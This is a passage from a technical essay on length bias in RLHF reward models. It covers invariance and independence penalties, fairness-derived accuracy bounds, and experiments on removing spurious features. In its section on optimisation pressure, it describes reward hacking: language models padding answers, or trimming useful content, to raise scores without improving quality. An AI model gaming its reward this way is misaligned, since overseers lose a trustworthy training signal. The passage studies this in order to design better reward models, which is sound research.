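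If the association between an attribute and the label is purely spurious, the best invariant predictor is the best choice for a worst-case dataset. The theorem also requires overlap, meaning that each value of the attribute that occurs with one label also occurs with another. If the attribute and the label share a common cause, that cause's effect on the label must add to the effect of the text that the attribute doesn't affect. In the argument, an opponent chooses the dataset. Where a predictor that uses an attribute such as sentiment beats the invariant predictor, overlap guarantees that similar cases exist with a different label. The opponent can build a dataset from those cases, and using sentiment makes predictions on it worse.

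Without pure spuriousness, the invariant predictor is generally not the best. In one counterexample by Veitch and colleagues, the text consists of a single feature that appears only when the label and the attribute both equal 1. If the label and the attribute are independent and each is 1 half the time, the feature appears in a quarter of the texts, always with label 1. Predicting 1 when it appears and 0 otherwise is right 75% of the time. An invariant predictor has to ignore the feature, so it is right only half the time. No shift in common causes or selection can make the feature misleading, since it never appears with label 0. Veitch and colleagues note that the invariant predictor excludes the part of the text that depends on both the label and the attribute "even when this information is useful in every domain".

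Annotator bias is a harder case than these theorems suggest. Anthis and Veitch show that when bias comes from certain kinds of selection, the best invariant predictor is also the most accurate predictor on unbiased data. For errors in the recorded label, they found no straightforward conditions under which this holds, because the result depends on how the true label turns into the recorded one. Length bias in preference data is an error in the recorded label, so even with no shared part, the theory does not guarantee that an invariant reward model will track quality best.

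### When length leads to fuller content

Suppose from here on that annotators always choose the better answer, so there is no bias to remove. Length and quality can still be correlated for at least three reasons.

Length may lead to fuller content. A writer with a page to fill looks for more to say, much as the enthusiastic reviewer does. Let $\ell$ be an answer's length and $c$ its useful content, both measured from their averages:

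$$c = a\ell + e$$

Here $a$ is the content that each unit of length usually adds, and $e$ is how much more content an answer has than is normal for its length. A score independent of length can use $e$ but not $a\ell$. If the norm is one useful fact per 100 words, a 600-word answer with six facts ties with a 200-word answer with two, and loses to a 200-word answer with three. The score measures density, which is a poor guide for a reader who needs all six facts.

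Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found evidence for this kind of link in the choices of a language model judge. They had GPT-4 answer instructions in its usual way, concisely, and in detail, and then compare the answers. Detailed answers beat the usual ones, which beat the concise ones. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and these repeated answers lost to the originals more often than they won. Padding answers with broad, unrelated detail also lowered their win rate. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the judge mainly through the amount of information in an answer.

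More information does not always make an answer better, however. In one of the paper's own examples, which asks whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred a long discussion while people preferred a shorter answer. Asking for detail may also change how organised or careful an answer is, as well as its length. The experiment shows that length bias is more than a preference for extra words, but it does not show how much of the extra information readers wanted.

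### When fuller content needs more words

Cause and effect can also run the other way. A writer decides what to include, and the length follows from that decision:

$$\ell = c + w$$

where $w$ is wordiness, the length that the content does not account for. Adding filler raises $w$ and leaves $c$ unchanged. A score equal to $c$ would therefore be counterfactually invariant to length and would also match quality perfectly. There is nothing to correct.

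An independence penalty acts on it anyway, because content and length are correlated. Suppose $c$ and $w$ are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Of all scores that are independent of length, the one that follows content most closely is

$$c-\tfrac12\ell = \tfrac12(c-w)$$

This score subtracts as much for wordiness as it adds for content. A thorough answer in wordy prose can therefore score lower than a thin one in terse prose, even though the annotators in this example care only about content. Independence is a much stronger requirement than invariance in this case, which Theorem 3.2 does not cover because in its graphs the attribute influences the text, not the reverse.

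Data on content and length cannot distinguish between the two links. With $a=\tfrac12$ and a suitable spread of $e$, the equation $c=a\ell+e$ gives the same joint distribution as $\ell=c+w$, with a correlation of 0.71 between content and length. An invariant score must discard the part of content caused by length under the first equation, but can keep all of the content under the second. The penalty has the same effect in both cases.

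Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy model of restaurant reviews to argue that nobody can define a spurious correlation without knowing the task and its causal structure. If reviewers happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, although swapping it for "sushi" would not change a sentence's sentiment. Conversely, if half of all positive sentences and half of all negative ones contain a negation, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts sentiment by itself, although changing either word reverses the meaning.

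Answers that are both complete and succinct would help a reward model separate content from length, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that they are rare because complete answers often need elaboration. They studied the effect of this kind of scarcity on a different pair of qualities, truthfulness and following instructions, using labels from a fixed formula that counted both. They then tested reward models on pairs of answers in which the usual correlation was reversed. Accuracy was 64.5% when the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. A reward model that rarely sees a short, complete answer probably has similar trouble learning to reward completeness rather than length.

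### When the prompt influences both

The prompt can also affect length and quality separately. Requests for a tutorial draw long answers, and a language model may also answer them more carefully than trivia questions, for reasons unrelated to length. Care is then part of the text that length does not affect, so an invariant score may use it. But across all prompts, careful answers are longer on average, so any reward for care makes the score correlate with length, and the penalty applies.

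Veitch and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their method requires the part of the input unaffected by the attribute to be statistically independent of it. A common cause can make the two dependent, and the method is then "overly conservative, throwing away more information than required".

For reward models, some of this loss may be harmless, since training can satisfy the penalty by shifting all the scores for one prompt together. But training may instead reduce the weight on care everywhere, which would also blur the difference between a careful and a careless answer to the same question. Kaur and colleagues found that when the features that matter differ between data sources, only independence conditions applied within each source remain valid. Here, prompts or types of prompt correspond to those sources.

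The value of length also depends on the prompt. In an example by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the best summary is more concise than the best piece of creative writing. Suppose 80% of preference pairs answer requests for explanations, where the longer answer should win by one point, and the other 20% answer requests for a single fact, where the shorter answer should win by one point. Longer answers are then ahead by 0.6 points on average. Subtracting 0.6 from every longer answer removes the average gap, but it cuts the longer answer's lead on explanations to 0.4 and raises the shorter answer's lead on single facts to 1.6. The correct answer still wins every pair, but real scores contain errors, which will now reverse more of the explanation pairs.

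Users can also be a common cause of response length and preference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive long technical answers, and prefer such answers because of their work. Training a reward model on pooled data to be independent of length would weaken a preference that is real for those users. Without that constraint, however, the model might favour technical detail for people who cannot use it.

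### A diagram with a shared part

Wang and colleagues divide the prompt and answer, $T$, into the same three parts as before, including the shared part. Their causal diagram also has a direct arrow from length to the label, which represents annotator bias. Length can therefore influence the label directly, which is the bias that designers want to remove, and also through the shared part and the true reward, which is a legitimate reason to prefer an answer.

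They then require the reward model to depend only on $T^{Z,\perp}$, the part that length does not affect, which closes both routes. They do not argue that the shared part is empty or unimportant, and in their introduction they describe the spurious factors as irrelevant aspects of the input. Their diagram allows length to change the content and the content to change the true reward, and in that case the description is wrong.

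The derivation also mistakenly bases the independence condition on $T^{L,\perp}$, the part that does not affect the label. Length may affect that part, so the argument works only with $T^{Z,\perp}$, the part that length does not affect. With that correction, the diagram supports the marginal penalty as a consequence of invariance. It does not support the conditional version, for which Wang and colleagues give a practical reason. Their direct arrow from length to label creates the same situation as the approval example, where conditioning on the label made an unbiased score look biased.

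Yang and colleagues avoid the conflict by using a simpler causal diagram, in which every factor in the text either causes the true reward or does not. They put length in the second group. Because the two groups share nothing, a reward that ignores length loses no quality signal. But this assumes that length never affects quality, so the diagram cannot represent an answer that is better because it is longer.

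Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once we know the prompt and the other features under study. They note that length often carries several effects at once, so their definition may class it as relevant to quality. Under this definition, whether length is spurious depends partly on which other features someone has measured. Length may add no information about quality if completeness is one of them, but otherwise it serves as a proxy for completeness.

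### The defence from optimisation pressure

There is a good argument for giving up the shared part on purpose. Wang and colleagues want to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model raises its score without giving better answers. Theorem 4.4 concerns prediction on texts that arise in the same way as before. Scoring answers during reinforcement learning is harder, because the training changes the texts in whatever way raises the score.

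Length is one of the easiest features of an answer to change. Suppose a reward model has learned, correctly, that 400-word answers usually contain more useful content than 200-word ones. During reinforcement learning, padding earns the same reward as useful content, so the language model pads its answers more and length stops being a sign of useful content. A reward model that ignored length would rank the original answers less accurately, but it might train a better language model. The experiments by Singhal and colleagues make this worry about padding credible, since nearly all of the gain in reward on WebGPT came from longer answers.

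The argument for independence is strongest when the reward model uses length as a stand-in for content, and weaker when the model scores the content directly. If the score rises only when an answer includes a correct worked example, padding does not raise it, and the extra length that the example needs does no harm. Discarding the reward for that content as well makes sense only if the reward model cannot distinguish useful detail from text that merely looks detailed. That may often be true on subjects where answers are hard to check, but it depends on the particular reward model's abilities, which the causal diagram does not show.

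An independence penalty is also a weak safeguard against this kind of exploitation. The defence requires a score that a language model cannot raise by changing length, but the penalty only makes score and length independent in the training data. In the example from Fawkes and Evans, the two are independent, yet a language model could make every answer score high by lengthening half of them and shortening the rest. In the case where content needs words, the penalty replaces one easy way to gain reward with another, because the penalised score $\tfrac12(c-w)$ rises whenever the model cuts a word that carries no content. Some cutting would be welcome, but the score would also rise if the model cut a useful fact along with enough connecting prose.

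Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from its reward for each token. The answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A per-token penalty is cruder than an independence penalty, so the result is not conclusive evidence against using one. But it shows that removing the reward for length can make a language model worse even when its answers get shorter as intended.

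Measuring accuracy on existing preference pairs cannot settle the issue either. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. The defence is a claim about what a language model will do after training on the corrected reward, so testing it requires training a model that way and judging its answers.

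## How much accuracy independence must cost

Part of the accuracy lost to an independence penalty is mathematically unavoidable, however the model is trained. Researchers in algorithmic fairness proved most of the relevant results for decisions such as loans and hiring, where the attribute is race or gender. Their proofs don't require the attribute to describe people, so the results also apply when the attribute is the length of an answer.

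### The base-rate bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, consider a program that gives a yes-or-no verdict on members of two groups. Suppose it judges whether answers are good. Let $p_S$ and $p_L$ be the base rates, meaning the shares of short and long answers that really are good, and let $q_S$ and $q_L$ be the shares that the program approves. If the verdict is independent of length, the error rates in the two groups satisfy

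$$\text{Err}_S+\text{Err}_L \;\ge\; |p_S-p_L|$$

The proof takes four steps:

1. In each group, the error rate is at least the gap between the share of good answers and the share approved, so $\text{Err}_S\ge|p_S-q_S|$ and $\text{Err}_L\ge|p_L-q_L|$. If 70 of 100 answers are good and the program approves 55, it must be wrong about at least 15.
2. Independence means that the program approves the same share of both groups, so $q_S=q_L=q$.
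3. Going from $p_S$ to $p_L$ by way of $q$ cannot be shorter than going directly, so $|p_S-p_L|\le|p_S-q|+|q-p_L|$.
4. By step 1, each distance on the right is no larger than that group's error rate. The two error rates therefore add up to at least $|p_S-p_L|$.

If 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good, a reward model that must approve both groups at the same rate will make errors even if it can identify good answers perfectly. Its error rates on the two groups sum to at least 0.30, so at least one of them is 0.15 or more. Approving 70% of each group can avoid mistakes on long answers, but it wrongly approves 30% of all short ones. Approving 55% of each can bring the error rate to 0.15 in both groups. The same reasoning applies to topic if a language model writes better answers about cooking than about tax law.

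The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. If 90% of answers are long, approving 70% of each group produces an overall error rate of only 3%, even though the error rate on short answers is 30%.

Penalties rarely achieve exact independence, and Zhao and Gordon show that any remaining gap in approval rates lowers the bound:

$$\text{Err}_S+\text{Err}_L\;\ge\;|p_S-p_L|-|q_S-q_L|$$

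If the program approves 60% of long answers and 50% of short ones, the minimum falls from 0.30 to 0.20. It reaches zero when the approval rates differ by as much as the base rates.

Zhao and Gordon tested this bound on 1994 US census records, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did, so if predictions are fully independent of gender, the error rates for men and women must sum to at least 0.197. They trained a neural network against an adversary that tried to recover gender, and raised the adversary's weight in stages.

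| Adversary's weight | Gap in approval rates | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 |

Most of the gap disappeared with few added errors, but the last increase in the adversary's weight added many errors and barely narrowed the gap further. The network's errors already summed to 0.275 without an adversary, so the theorem did not require any more. A reward model that makes many mistakes may likewise become independent of length with few extra errors, whereas a nearly perfect one must add errors equal to the full difference in base rates.

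### From verdicts to scores

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) extends the bound to scores, which are what reward models produce. It uses the Wasserstein distance between the quality of short and long answers, which is the average absolute difference in quality between answers at the same rank when each group is sorted from worst to best. If a score is independent of length, its average absolute errors in the two groups sum to at least this distance, which is never smaller than the difference in average quality.

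In one of Zhao's examples, quality has the same bell-shaped spread in both groups but averages −1 in one and 1 in the other. The best independent score removes each group's average. It is off by 1 for every case, so the two groups' errors add up to 2, which is the minimum. A reward model that scored short and long answers this way would still rank the answers within each group correctly. It would make mistakes only when comparing a short answer with a long one.

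Reducing dependence only partway avoids most of the accuracy loss that full independence requires. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) measures the loss as added squared error and the dependence as a squared Wasserstein distance. It proves that the smallest possible increase in error from cutting dependence to a fraction $\alpha$ of its original value is $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ of the increase from removing it entirely. Halving the dependence can therefore add less than 9% of the full increase. However, because the distance is squared, halving it narrows the gap between group averages by only 29%. Halving the gap itself adds at least 25% of the full increase.

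### The frontier between accuracy and independence

Many penalties act on the hidden state, where accuracy can fall by more than the attribute's usefulness suggests. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, describe each possible hidden state by how much information it carries about the label and how much about the attribute. The frontier is the most information it can carry about the label at each level of dependence on the attribute. They use "invariance" to mean statistical independence from the attribute, which does not involve counterfactuals.

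For a yes-or-no label $Y$ and a two-valued attribute $Z$, both of which the input fully determines, a hidden state that is independent of $Z$ can reveal at most

$$H(Y)-|p_S-p_L|\,H(Z)$$

bits about the label. $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. If half of the answers are long and the base rates are 70% and 40%, quality has 0.99 bits of uncertainty and independence gives up 0.30 of them. Yet length by itself reveals only 0.07 bits about quality. The loss is over four times as large because the hidden state has to make 30% of the long answers, all of them good, look the same as 30% of the short ones, all of them bad. Within that group nothing about quality survives.

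For numerical attributes and labels, the limit depends on their correlation $\rho$. If a score explains a share $\alpha$ of the variance in length, with $\alpha$ between 0 and $\rho^2$, the share of the variance in quality that it can explain is at most

$$\Big(\rho\sqrt{\alpha}+\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-\alpha)}\Big)^2$$

which is a rearranged form of the expression that Zhao and colleagues prove. At $\alpha=0$ it equals $1-\rho^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, an independent score can explain 75% of the variance in quality. Letting the score explain 1% of the variance in length raises this to 83%, and 5% raises it to 91%. At 25% the limit disappears. The last traces of dependence are by far the most expensive to remove, as in Chzhen and Schreuder's result. When the underlying features follow a normal distribution, some hidden state actually reaches each of these limits.

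### Coverage, padding and correctness

These bounds treat the label as the truth. A preference label also contains annotator bias, which the penalty is supposed to remove, so a fair test has to weigh the benefit against the loss. Suppose each answer has three independent features, all normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1: coverage $C$, padding $V$ and correctness $E$. Coverage and padding both take up space, while quality depends on coverage and correctness:

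$$L=C+V,\qquad Q=C+E$$

In this case, fuller content needs more words. Annotators rate each answer by $Q+bL$, where $Q$ is its quality, $L$ is its length, and $b$ is the strength of their length bias, and they choose the answer they rate higher. At $b=1$, a unit of length raises the rating as much as a unit of quality.

Length and quality each have variance 2 and share only coverage, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Subtracting the part of quality that length predicts leaves

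$$Q-\tfrac12L=\tfrac12C-\tfrac12V+E$$

which has zero covariance with length and, for normal variables, is therefore independent of it. No other independent score does better. If a score $S$ is uncorrelated with $L$, its covariance with $Q$ equals its covariance with $Q-\tfrac12L$. That cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, and it reaches this maximum only when $S$ rises in a straight line with $Q-\tfrac12L$. The correlation with quality is then 0.87, whose square is the 75% from the frontier.

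As in the earlier version of this case, which left out correctness, the independent score halves the weight on content and penalizes padding. This result doesn't depend on the bias $b$, because removing the part of $Q+bL$ that length predicts always leaves $Q-\tfrac12L$. The penalty removes all of the annotators' bias, but it also removes $\tfrac12L$, the part of $Q$ that length predicts.

If a score and quality are jointly normal with correlation $r$, the score ranks a share $\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arcsin r$ of pairs correctly. This follows from the formula for Kendall's tau in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009). Tau is the share of pairs that two measures order alike minus the share they order differently, and for jointly normal variables it equals $\tfrac2\pi\arcsin r$.

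| Score | Correlation with quality | Pairs ranked correctly | Pairs with the longer answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality itself | 1.00 | 100% | 67% |
| Uncorrected, b = 0.25 | 0.98 | 94% | 73% |
| Uncorrected, b = 1 | 0.87 | 83% | 83% |
| Uncorrected, b = 2 | 0.76 | 77% | 89% |
| Independent of length | 0.87 | 83% | 50% |

With mild bias, the penalty lowers ranking accuracy by 11 points. It has no net effect on accuracy at $b=1$ and improves it only when $b$ is larger, with a gain of 6 points at $b=2$.

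### When the penalty breaks even

In the last two columns of the table, the independent score misranks a share of pairs equal to the real advantage of longer answers over an even split, and the annotators' ratings misrank a share equal to the bias they add towards longer answers. Quality favours the longer answer in 67% of pairs, 17 points above an even split, and the independent score misranks 17%. At $b=0.25$, the annotators favour the longer answer in 73% of pairs, 6 points more than quality does, and their ratings misrank 6%. The penalty therefore reduces misranking only if more than half of the labels' tilt towards longer answers is bias.

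This rule holds for any normally distributed quality and length with a positive correlation, provided that the bias is a fixed multiple of length. In terms of $b$, when quality and length have equal variance, the break-even point is

$$b^*=\frac{\rho}{1-2\rho^2}$$

The break-even point is 0.10 when the correlation between length and quality is 0.1, 0.37 when it is 0.3, and 2.1 when it is 0.6. Above a correlation of 0.71 there is no break-even point, because ranking answers by length alone is more accurate than ranking them by the best score that ignores length.

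In the WebGPT data, annotators chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs. Under the rule, making the reward model independent of length would improve its ranking if the longer answer were truly better in fewer than about 53% of these pairs, and it would misrank at most 5.7% of them. In real data, random annotator errors pull the observed share towards 50%, which makes both the bias and the real link between length and quality look smaller than they are. Reward models can also exaggerate the preference for length in their labels, as Singhal and colleagues found, and correction is then more worthwhile than the rule implies.

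A weaker penalty could do better than either no penalty or full independence. As the penalty's weight rises, the best score moves from $Q+bL$ towards $Q-\tfrac12L$, passing through $Q$. The right weight is the one at which the score's correlation with length equals quality's correlation with length, which is 0.5 in this example. But the labels aren't enough to identify that weight, because a strong real link between quality and length with little bias can produce the same ratings as a weak link with more bias. If the bias also differs between prompts, no single weight is right for all of them.

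The result also depends on what counts as quality. The example assumes that readers don't mind padding, but most do. If each unit of padding lowered quality by half a unit, the independent score would misrank 8% of pairs instead of 17%. If padding did as much harm as coverage did good, quality and length would be uncorrelated and the penalty would recover quality exactly. The case for independence is therefore strongest on tasks where extra words hurt about as often as they help.

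### Why conditioning on the label fails differently

The conditional penalty compares only answers with the same label. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) recommends it because the base-rate bound doesn't apply to it. The argument assumes that the labels record quality, in which case a perfect predictor approves every good answer and rejects every bad one at any length. It therefore passes the conditional test even if 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good.

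In the example with coverage and padding, the label is the rating $Y=Q+bL$. A score equal to this biased rating passes because it does not vary among answers with the same rating. True quality, $Q=Y-bL$, fails because it falls by $b$ for each extra unit of length among equally rated answers. The rating itself is the best score that passes. Once the rating is known, quality and length determine each other, so a score that gives no further information about length can give none about quality. At $b=2$, the conditional penalty would leave ranking accuracy at 77% whatever its weight.

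Developers condition on a coarser label, which is whether an answer was chosen or rejected. This label has the same problem, as in the earlier example of annotators who approved every long answer. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) analyse the reverse error, in which annotators mark some good members of one group as bad, and find that a correct program fails the conditional test there too.

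A narrower condition requires equal approval rates only among answers that annotators marked as good. The correct program meets this condition because all of those answers really are good. Blum and Stangl prove that the program that is most accurate on the biased data while meeting the condition is also the best one on the true data, if base rates are equal, the labels are not too noisy and the mislabelled group is not too large. The proof does not cover annotators who also approve bad long answers for their length, which is the usual worry about padding.

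They also call marginal independence inadequate for mislabelled data, which seems to be a mistake. Mislabelling an example does not change its correct answer, so if the groups have equal base rates, a correct program still approves the same share of each and satisfies marginal independence. Their objection does hold for the other bias they study, where good examples from one group are missing from the data.

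### What ranking accuracy leaves out

All of these percentages describe a fixed set of answers, which suits a developer who samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that accuracy is a strong signal of performance in that use, but that high accuracy is necessary and not sufficient for reinforcement learning.

The two scores tie on accuracy at $b=1$, but training on them can have very different effects. Suppose a language model starts out writing answers with the distribution of $C$, $V$ and $E$ above, and reinforcement learning maximises the score minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then shifts the average of each feature in proportion to its weight in the score. If each score moves the language model by half a unit of KL divergence, the averages change as follows.

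| Training score | Coverage | Padding | Correctness | Quality | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, b = 1 | +0.82 | +0.41 | +0.41 | +1.22 | +1.22 |
| Independent of length | +0.41 | −0.41 | +0.82 | +1.22 | 0 |

Both scores rank 83% of pairs correctly and produce the same gain in quality, but the resulting language models differ. The first model covers more and pads more, while the second makes fewer errors and leaves more out. A reader who minds padding even slightly would prefer the second. Real training probably strengthens that preference, because a language model can add padding almost without limit, but not correct facts.

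The starting language model also determines which ranking errors matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified language model with a single prompt, that wrong scores have a negligible effect on training if they fall on answers the model hardly ever writes. An independent score that underrates long, thorough answers may thus do little damage to a language model that rarely produces them, though it also does little to train that model to write them. Some errors even help, because training can stall on mediocre answers that are already common, and scoring those too low pushes the language model towards better ones. If the model's usual long answers are mediocre, underrating them could speed up learning.

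Shang and colleagues used this theory to build versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm. In experiments with three families of language models, these measures typically predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

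## Why removing one attribute damages other features

The bounds in the last section describe the best possible score that is independent of length. A trained reward model can lose more quality signal than those bounds require, because removing length may also damage other features unintentionally. Some features matter only in combination with length. Others hardly vary in the training data, and the model used length as a proxy for them. A network may also store length and a useful feature in the same place. Most of the evidence comes from text classifiers and image models, so applying it to reward models requires some inference.

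### Features that work in combination

In a review that begins "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", the director's name doesn't affect whether the review is positive. A classifier may still learn to use the name if famous directors get mostly good reviews in its training data. The word "not" can also correlate with a label because of how the data was collected, but deleting it changes what a sentence means. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out that researchers call both features spurious, although a good classifier should ignore the name and use the "not".

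They separate the two cases with a pair of probabilities from the theory of causation. Let $x$ be the value of a feature $X$ in some text, $y$ the text's label, and $Y(\cdot)$ the label the text would have if only that feature were different. The probability of necessity is

$$\text{PN}=P\big(Y(X\neq x)\neq y \mid X=x,\,Y=y\big)$$

and the probability of sufficiency is

$$\text{PS}=P\big(Y(X=x)=y \mid X\neq x,\,Y\neq y\big)$$

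Necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. Sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would change that label to the original text's label. Both are averages over many contexts. The director's name is low on both. The word "not" is high on necessity but low on sufficiency, since its effect depends on the words around it.

Joshi and colleagues ran experiments on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Programs often learn to assume that sentences with many words in common imply each other. This shortcut fails on some pairs, but the shared words can still affect the correct answer. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", and replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence breaks the implication. The researchers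 had a language model replace such features in 20 sampled examples, then relabelled the results themselves. They estimated necessity, the probability that changing a feature changes the label, at 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark.

They then tried to remove word overlap from RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on data in which overlap and label were independent. They used iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly finds and deletes a direction that predicts the attribute. At around 300 rounds, classifiers became much worse at detecting overlap, but accuracy on the task also fell sharply. It fell most on sentence pairs with high overlap and no implication, where relying on overlap gives the wrong answer. By comparison, accuracy fell little when they removed "!!", a mark they had planted in the data so that 90% of the examples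 containing it had the same label.

Part of the difference may come from how much the procedure deleted. Word overlap was harder to remove than the punctuation mark, and 300 rounds can delete up to 300 of the model's 1,024 dimensions. Still, the theory would predict that a feature is hard to remove when many others depend on it.

### Why balancing the data is not enough

A gentler approach is to balance the training data, rather than change the model, so that the attribute no longer predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on sentence pairs with high word overlap, with every label equally common, and tested it on pairs with low overlap. Although overlap had never predicted the label in training, the model did poorly, especially on pairs in which the first sentence implies the second. The two groups require different knowledge. Knowing that "the whole week" and "the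 entire week" mean the same is often enough for a high-overlap pair, while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. When the same test was run with the punctuation mark instead of overlap, performance hardly varied between groups.

Balancing also left information about overlap in the model's hidden states. On a measure of how easily a classifier can extract a feature, overlap scored 3.5 before balancing and 3.6 after, while the punctuation mark's score fell from 47.6 to 10.2. Two other debiasing methods hardly reduced the punctuation score or left it slightly higher, so debiasing does not always make an irrelevant feature harder to extract.

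An artificial task in the same paper shows that one feature can be useless for prediction without another. Each input is a string of ten symbols, and the label is 1 if either the first two symbols match or the symbol 2 appears somewhere, but not both. Suppose each condition is true half the time, independently of the other. Someone who knows only whether the first two symbols match can only guess the label. Yet the label is statistically independent of whether a 2 appears, so a score equal to the label would satisfy any penalty that enforces this independence.

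Length can play the same part in a reward model. Suppose half of all prompts ask for a brief answer and half for a detailed one, and an answer is good if it follows that request. Good answers are then not longer than bad ones on average, and a penalty on the final score would leave a correct reward model unchanged. Erasing length inside the network, before the model has compared it with the request, would reduce the model to guessing. If the model makes the comparison in layers before the erasure, the result could survive, so the harm should depend on where the erasure acts.

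A reward model also needs some information about length to recognise padding, since five useful points may be plenty for a 150-word answer but too few for a 900-word one. Removing length from the hidden states could therefore make the model worse at marking down verbose answers, which is what the removal was meant to improve. Joshi and colleagues mention that their analysis covers text length, but they did not test length, and their classifiers were not reward models.

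### A shortcut that fills gaps in the data

Removing a feature can also raise error when the feature adds no information at all. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this with two core features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and one training example. The target and the spurious feature are

$$y=2z_1+2z_2,\qquad s=z_1+\alpha z_2$$

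Anyone who knows $z_1$ and $z_2$ can calculate $s$, so deleting $s$ seems to lose nothing. The training example has $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, which makes $s=1$ and $y=2$. Many sets of weights fit this one example perfectly. In problems like this, the usual training method tends towards the set with the smallest sum of squares.

Without $s$, the model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and, having seen no variation in $z_2$, a weight of 0 on that. With $s$ available, it can split the work by giving $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. The two models predict

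$$\hat y_{\text{without}}=2z_1,\qquad \hat y_{\text{with}}=z_1+s=2z_1+\alpha z_2$$

The correct weight on $z_2$ is 2. Deleting $s$ therefore raises the error whenever $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4, because those values are closer to 2 than 0 is. If $\alpha=1$, a new case with $z_1=z_2=1$ has a true value of 4. The model with $s$ predicts 3, and the model without it predicts 2.

Khani and Liang prove a general version for linear models that have more features than training examples. Using the spurious feature lowers the error when two conditions hold. First, its relation to the target must have the same sign in the combinations of features that the training data cover and in those they leave out, with the omitted combinations scaled by how much they vary in the test data. Second, the weight the model learns for the feature must be less than twice the weight that would best predict the part of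 the target that the training data leave uncovered. Knowing how the spurious feature relates to the target is not enough to check either condition. Removing the feature can make predictions better or worse, even in a balanced dataset.

Length fits this setup well because the text of an answer fixes its length. Suppose quality rises by 2 points for each unit of explanation and each unit of safety warnings, falls by 2 for each unit of repetition, and every unit adds the same amount of length. If the training data contain only explanation, the calculation above gives these credits:

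| Content | True value per unit | Credit with length available | Credit without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety warnings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Repetition | −2 | 1 | 0 |

Removing length increases the error on warnings from 1 to 2 and reduces the error on repetition from 3 to 2. The effect on accuracy depends on whether warnings or repetition are more common in the answers the model later scores. Preference data contain far more than one example, but they probably include few examples of some kinds of useful content, and a reward model may be using length as a rough guide to those kinds.

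This too is an inference, because Khani and Liang studied squared error, not the ranking loss, and they removed a feature by deleting an input. Length can't be deleted from the text a reward model scores, so a penalty has to suppress it by changing how the model uses the content. That could do more harm than their theory describes.

### Who gains and who loses

Khani and Liang also tested neural networks on images in two experiments, each with 1,000 labelled examples. In the first, the network saw two handwritten digits side by side and had to name the left one. The spurious feature was the right digit's label, which matched the left digit 90% of the time. In the second, the network judged from celebrity photographs whether the person was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings. The last column of the table gives results for their proposed remedy.

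| Test group | Share of cases | Accuracy with the feature | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Digits match | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Digits differ | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| Photographs, all | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
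| Lipstick only | 29% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 16% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Overall accuracy fell by a point or less, but that small change combines much larger gains and losses. Removing the shortcut helped where it predicted the wrong answer and hurt where it predicted the right one. A reward model that could no longer use length would presumably improve on pairs where the shorter answer is better and get worse on the rest, so most of the damage might not show up in overall accuracy. In the digit experiment, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew. If reward models behave the same way, the harm should be greatest for kinds of prompts that are rare in the preference data.

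A third experiment stopped a program that detects toxic comments from using identity words, such as "gay" or "Chinese". Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Khani and Liang attribute part of this drop to annotators who had marked harmless comments as toxic because they contained such words. That part of the drop is appropriate, just as a reward model should agree less with biased labels once it stops copying them.

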